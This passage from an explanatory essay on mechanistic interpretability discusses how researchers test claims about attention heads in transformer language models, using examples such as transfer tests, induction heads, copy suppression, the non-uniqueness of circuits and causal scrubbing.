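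Wu, Yang and colleagues also built questions with four lists, where only the link identified the right one. The model often quoted the link correctly, but changing only the link's target left its answer the same in 95.6% of cases. After training on such questions, the model answered 99.8% correctly. It would be fair to say that the original five heads attend to the link, but not that they follow it.

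### A better supported case

In *Characterize Then Distill*, Saha Roy (2026) studied how Qwen3-14B assigns diagnosis codes to hospital discharge summaries. The prompt lists 5,651 possible codes. The first letter of a code indicates its chapter, a broad area of medicine. The model writes this letter as a single token, so one can measure how strongly each of the 1,600 heads supports the letter when the model chooses it.

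Saha Roy first ran the procedure at positions in ordinary prose with a random letter as the target, where there was no decision to find. Even after a correction for multiple tests, it identified 309 heads as supporting the letter and 282 as opposing it, together more than a third of all heads. Saha Roy subtracted these background effects before ranking the heads.

Removing the eight highest-ranked heads reduced the model's preference for the letter it had written by a median of 62%, while removing eight random heads barely reduced it. Saha Roy also copied the eight highest-ranked heads' outputs into the model's run on another patient's summary, where the model favoured a different letter. This restored 67% of the original preference, while copying the outputs of eight random heads restored almost none.

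The experiments also tested which tokens particular heads use. When the model chooses between two similar codes, head 30.11 attends to an earlier mention of the code the model doesn't choose. Blocking this attention removed the head's entire effect on the choice, while blocking its attention to other, comparable tokens removed none of it. This is much stronger evidence than an attention map because it links what the head attends to with its effect on the choice.

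The evidence supports saying that head 30.11's effect on this choice depends on reading the earlier mention, but it still doesn't show that the head compares the two codes. When Saha Roy replaced the earlier mention in the text, the model's preference fell, with no detectable difference between filler and another code. The replacement may have lowered the preference simply by disrupting the text.

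These heads explain the codes the model chooses, which are often wrong. Its F1 score, where 1 is perfect, was 0.168.

### Moving a computation to another prompt

Copying a head's output into another prompt can also test whether the head carries an operation, such as addition. *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) applied this test to heads that had passed several weaker ones.

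The study used Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, all trained to follow instructions. It covered five families of computation: arithmetic, comparing numbers, properties of numbers such as being odd or prime, dates and clock times. Each family had 25 prompts written from fixed templates. There were four tests:

1. Necessity: set a head's output to zero at every position and measure how much the log-probability of the right answer falls. A head is selective if this harms one family more than any other.
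2. Decodability: train a simple classifier to tell from the head's output which family or operation a prompt belongs to.
3. Repair: after removing the head, put back its normal output at the prompt's positions only, or at the answer's positions only.
4. Transfer: copy the head's output from a prompt that asks for one operation into a prompt that asks for another, and check whether the answer changes accordingly.

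Restoring a head's own output at every position would completely undo the removal, whatever the head did. The repair test is informative only about when the model needs that output, not about what the output contains.

Quirke removed groups of up to five heads in each of 18 combinations of model and family, including factual questions as a comparison. The damage was clearly selective in 13 of the combinations. The classifiers identified the family from the outputs of the selected groups with 76% to 93% accuracy.

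Clock times in Qwen looked like a promising case. Removing the top five heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875, making the answer about 6.5 times less likely. The largest fall in any other family was 0.486. Restoring the output of the leading head, 0.0, at the prompt's positions repaired 82% of the damage, and restoring it at the answer's positions repaired 6%.

If head 0.0 carries the operation, then copying its output from "What time is it 2 hours after 3:00?" into the same question with "before" should make 5:00 more likely. In tests of this kind, the log-probability of the addition answer rose by 1.209. But it rose by 1.338 when the output came from a control prompt that asked for the same operation as the target, so the rise couldn't be due to addition in particular. Other wrong answers also became more likely.

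Head 0.0 is in the first layer, where it can read only the token embeddings, so its output unsurprisingly carries general information about the words in the prompt. Calling it "the time-addition head" would have been wrong, even though it had passed the three weaker tests.

In other combinations, copying the output hardly helped the source prompt's answer or made it less likely:

| Model and family | Head | Damage repaired at the prompt | Change in log-probability of the source prompt's answer |
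|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, number properties | 0.5 | 100% | +0.001 |
| Llama, comparison | 8.11 | 95% | −0.21 |
| Llama, comparison | 6.4 | 104% | −0.02 |
| Mistral, dates | 25.12 | 102% | +0.001 |

(A repair of more than 100% means that the right answer ended up slightly more likely than in the intact model.)

Quirke ran the full transfer test, with its controls, in about 8 of the 15 combinations of three models and five families. None showed a clean transfer of the computation. In Qwen, head 23.12 looked important for arithmetic, but its output mattered almost entirely at the answer's positions. Tests on more prompts showed that the damage to exact answers wasn't specific to arithmetic, so the head is better described as supporting the answer than as doing arithmetic.

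### Whether the transfer test could have succeeded

A failed transfer is informative only if the method can detect a computation that is present. Quirke therefore tried the method on two cases with a known positive result.

One experiment added a function vector to the residual stream. When Qwen's prompt didn't specify the task, this raised the success rate from 26.7% to 80%. But when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite task, the vector never changed the answer. The tests on heads were like this second, harder case, because the target prompt always asked for a different operation.

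The other control was a small two-layer transformer that Quirke trained from three random starts and that learned to add and subtract modulo 10. One of the three models stored the choice of operation in a compact form in the residual stream, and changing this stored choice made the model perform the other operation 94% of the time, up from 4%. The strongest control intervention reached 33%. The other two models did not store the choice in this form, so they could not be used to test the method.

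Neither control shows that the test would detect an operation carried by heads in a large model when the prompt contradicts that operation. The test might miss it because the word "before" is still in the target prompt, where every other head can read it, and one altered head may not outweigh them.

Quirke also tried a direction in Qwen's residual stream that distinguishes plus from minus in problems like (a + b) × c. In 32 trials from plus to minus and 32 from minus to plus, adding this direction never produced the answer for the other operation. The true success rate for each set could still be as high as 10.9%. In one of the two sets, the intervention hardly affected the model, so that failure is weaker evidence. Problems of the form (a + b) + c gave the same result.

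Quirke concludes that one of the four kinds of evidence can be present without another, but leaves open whether the models have a transferable representation of an operation. MLPs, other groups of heads or other directions might carry one. The prompts were few and written by hand, no model had more than 8 billion parameters, and the results for attention heads lack a complete set of confidence intervals.

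The successful transplant in Saha Roy's experiment is consistent with this. Saha Roy copied the heads' outputs at the position where the model writes the letter, so the heads may have carried a letter that was already determined. Quirke tried to move the operation that leads to an answer. A head could pass Saha Roy's test and fail Quirke's if it carries a result but plays no part in computing it.

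### Induction heads and in-context learning

The basic role of induction heads is well supported. In small models, the weights show how the heads match an earlier token and copy the one after it. Olsson and colleagues wanted to support a much broader claim, that these heads are responsible for most in-context learning in transformers of any size.

They studied 34 transformers over the course of training, with more than 50,000 ablations of single heads, and gave six lines of evidence:

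1. Induction heads form early in training, at the same time as in-context learning suddenly improves.
2. Changing the architecture so that induction heads can form at a different time moves the improvement by the same amount.
3. Removing induction heads from small models greatly reduces in-context learning.
4. Heads that copy exact repeats also respond to more abstract similarities.
5. The mechanism found in small models could naturally be adapted to such similarities.
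6. Many measurements change smoothly from small to large models, which suggests that the mechanism stays the same.

The heads and the improvement could appear at the same time because some other change in the model produces both. The second line of evidence is stronger because the researchers changed the architecture themselves. But an architectural change can affect more than one mechanism, while removing a head tests that head directly.

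Olsson and colleagues graded their evidence separately for two versions of the claim:

| Claim about induction heads | Small models with attention only | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| They contribute to in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They account for most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

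Reporting the evidence this way shows which wording it supports for each kind of model. The precaution was also sensible, given what Yin and Steinhardt later found in larger models. In those models, "Induction heads contribute to in-context learning" is true if in-context learning means predicting long texts better, the measure used in 2022. "Induction heads are the mechanism of in-context learning" is too broad, because the heads add little to learning a task from examples.

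### Copy suppression

A role found on one task can also be too narrow. In the indirect-object circuit of GPT-2 small, heads 10.7 and 11.10 lower the logit of "Mary", the right answer. Judged on this task alone, the two heads seem to hurt the model's predictions.

*Copy Suppression* (2023), by McDougall and colleagues, describes both heads more generally. When the model is about to predict a token that has already appeared in the text, the heads attend to the earlier occurrence and lower that token's logit. "Mary" is one such token, because earlier heads have already copied it toward the output.

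This account explains both where the head attends and what it does to the output. The head matches a query, which reflects what the model is about to predict, with a key, which reflects the token at an earlier position. The OV circuit then lowers that token's logit. The researchers used the weights to test the matching step. They ran the same test on every head in GPT-2 Medium, and found weaker cases of copy suppression in Pythia models. The Pythia models were trained without dropout and with separate embedding and unembedding matrices, so copy suppression does not require dropout or a shared matrix.

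Most of head 10.7's effect on the model's prediction error comes directly from what it adds to the output. The rest passes through later components, and *Copy Suppression* attributes up to half of that indirect effect to head 11.10. After 10.7 suppresses a token, the model predicts it less strongly, so 11.10 has less to suppress, and removing 10.7 makes 11.10 suppress more.

The description also lets us predict a result that would be hard to guess from the attention patterns. If we hide 10.7's output from 11.10 but leave it in place for the final prediction, both heads should suppress the same token, and the model should suppress it too much. We could not predict this from a vaguer role such as "opposes the right answer", because it doesn't specify what makes 11.10 respond.

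### A description that can be wrong

Luger and colleagues found the answer-selection head in Claude Haiku 3.5 harder to explain. Their best guess, that it finds content the model is about to repeat, was too vague to test.

Their evidence came from a handful of texts. In a multiple-choice question, a query feature for "about to give the answer" matched a key feature for "correct answer". Different features matched in a similar way in a text about classifying sentiment and in a dialogue between two speakers. Each time, the key marked content as relevant, the query indicated that the model was about to produce such content, and the OV circuit copied it.

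The similarity is real, but the head could have either one job or many jobs with the same structure. For example, the multiple-choice query feature never matches the sentiment key feature, because the two are not active together. The strongest argument for a single job is that the head's key matrix brings the features for different kinds of relevant content close together. By contrast, for the head that handles line breaks, words and years, the same analysis found that the features closest to a year feature were all about years.

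If we learn which content is "relevant" by looking at where the head attends, then the head always attends to relevant content and no example can count against the description. A testable description would have to specify in advance, from the text alone, which tokens the head should attend to. Luger and colleagues note that they or another model acting as a grader could then check it against every example in a dataset.

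Their other heads show that a precise description is useful even when it fails, because researchers can find where it works and where it doesn't. "Attends between the two parts of any year from 1000 to 1999" was specific enough that a simple test could reveal the years where it failed. The same-set suppression rule was also specific enough to test, and it succeeded on sentences written for that purpose but fell short on ordinary text.

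### When several explanations pass

A precise description can pass every test without being the only one that does. Méloux and colleagues found 85 subnetworks in their small XOR network that computed XOR perfectly on their own. For each one, an average of 535.8 different assignments of logic gates to neurons fitted the activations.

The causal test of the two candidate algorithms was no more decisive. One algorithm computes XOR as "at least one input is true, but not both", and the other as "only the first is true, or only the second is". 159 sets of matching neurons passed the test perfectly. Together with the circuit interpretations, this gave more than 45,000 explanations, most of them incompatible with one another.

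As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons each, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had only one interpretation. Training a network to compute several functions at once reduced the number, but only up to about four functions. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

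These counts may exaggerate the problem for language models. XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from a small amount of added noise, so few observations could rule an interpretation out. Some of the 85 circuits may also differ only in connections that have no effect. A language model can be tested on far more inputs, but it also has far more parts. Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who expects the ambiguity to disappear at scale has to show why.

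The smallest circuit isn't necessarily the correct explanation, since needing one more neuron than another doesn't make an explanation wrong. Published circuits in language models aren't always as small as they could be, either. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* reports that in two of the circuits it tested, removing 20% of the connections made little difference to how well the circuit approximated the model. A head's presence in a published circuit is therefore weak evidence that the model needs that head.

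One reply is that an explanation can be useful without being unique. If two accounts correctly predict when a model will fail and what will happen when we change it, an engineer can use either. Méloux and colleagues see the dispute about patching directions this way, because the critics of Makelov and colleagues also argued that the resulting explanation still lets people predict and control the model.

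This reply is convincing for the predictions that someone has tested. Two accounts that match on those predictions may still differ on a new kind of input, or on what happens when further training changes the model. The evidence needed also depends on the claim being made about the head. "Changing this head's output changes the answer in this way" can be true under several accounts of the model. Calling it "the lookup head" requires ruling out the other accounts, because the name implies that the lookup happens there and not elsewhere.

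### Testing a whole hypothesis at once

Most of the tests so far change a single head or group of heads. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* describes a stricter method that tests every part of an explanation together. The researcher writes the explanation as a diagram of simple steps and specifies which part of the model carries out each one. The diagram then determines which activations should be interchangeable.

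Redwood's introductory example has a model that receives three numbers. The hypothesis is that part A checks whether the first number is greater than 3, part B checks whether the second is, and part D combines the results with "or". The third number and another part, C, are supposed to be irrelevant. On the input (5, 6, 7), the hypothesis permits these replacements:

- A's activation can come from any input whose first number is above 3, such as (8, 0, 4).
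- B's activation can come from any input whose second number is above 3, such as (1, 9, 2).
- C's activation can come from any input at all.

The method makes all the permitted replacements at once, choosing the other inputs at random. It starts at the output and works backward, so it also replaces the inputs to A and B wherever they are irrelevant under the hypothesis. If the hypothesis is right, the model should perform as well as before, even though its activations now come from many different inputs.

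We might claim that an induction head needs only the label "preceded by Aunt" from the earlier head at "Sally". To test this, we could replace the earlier head's output there with its output at any other word that follows "Aunt", in any text. If the prediction got worse, the original output must carry something else that matters. Ordinary patching could miss this, because it usually restores the whole output, including anything the explanation left out.

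Redwood Research applied the method to induction in a two-layer model and to a small transformer that decides whether a string of brackets is balanced. The proposed explanation of the bracket model gave roles to three heads. Heads 1.0 and 2.0 check that the string starts with an opening bracket and has equal numbers of both kinds, and head 2.1 checks that no closing bracket comes too early. To test head 2.1's role, one can replace its output with its output on any string that has the same result on that check, while replacing the other two heads' outputs according to their own check.

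The search for XOR circuits deleted everything outside a circuit and tested whether the circuit still worked. Causal scrubbing is a harder test. It keeps the excluded parts active but fills them with activations from unrelated inputs, so performance should drop if the model normally relies on those parts. Some of the 85 circuits might fail this test.

But causal scrubbing can't eliminate every wrong explanation, as Redwood acknowledges. It checks whether an activation and the proposed step sort the inputs into the same groups, and different descriptions can produce the same groups. A hypothesis can also pass automatically because it is vague. If we claim only that a head depends on the entire input, no other input counts as equivalent, so there is nothing to replace. A good score is therefore evidence for a head's role only if the hypothesis was specific enough to permit replacements that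 could have worsened the model's performance.
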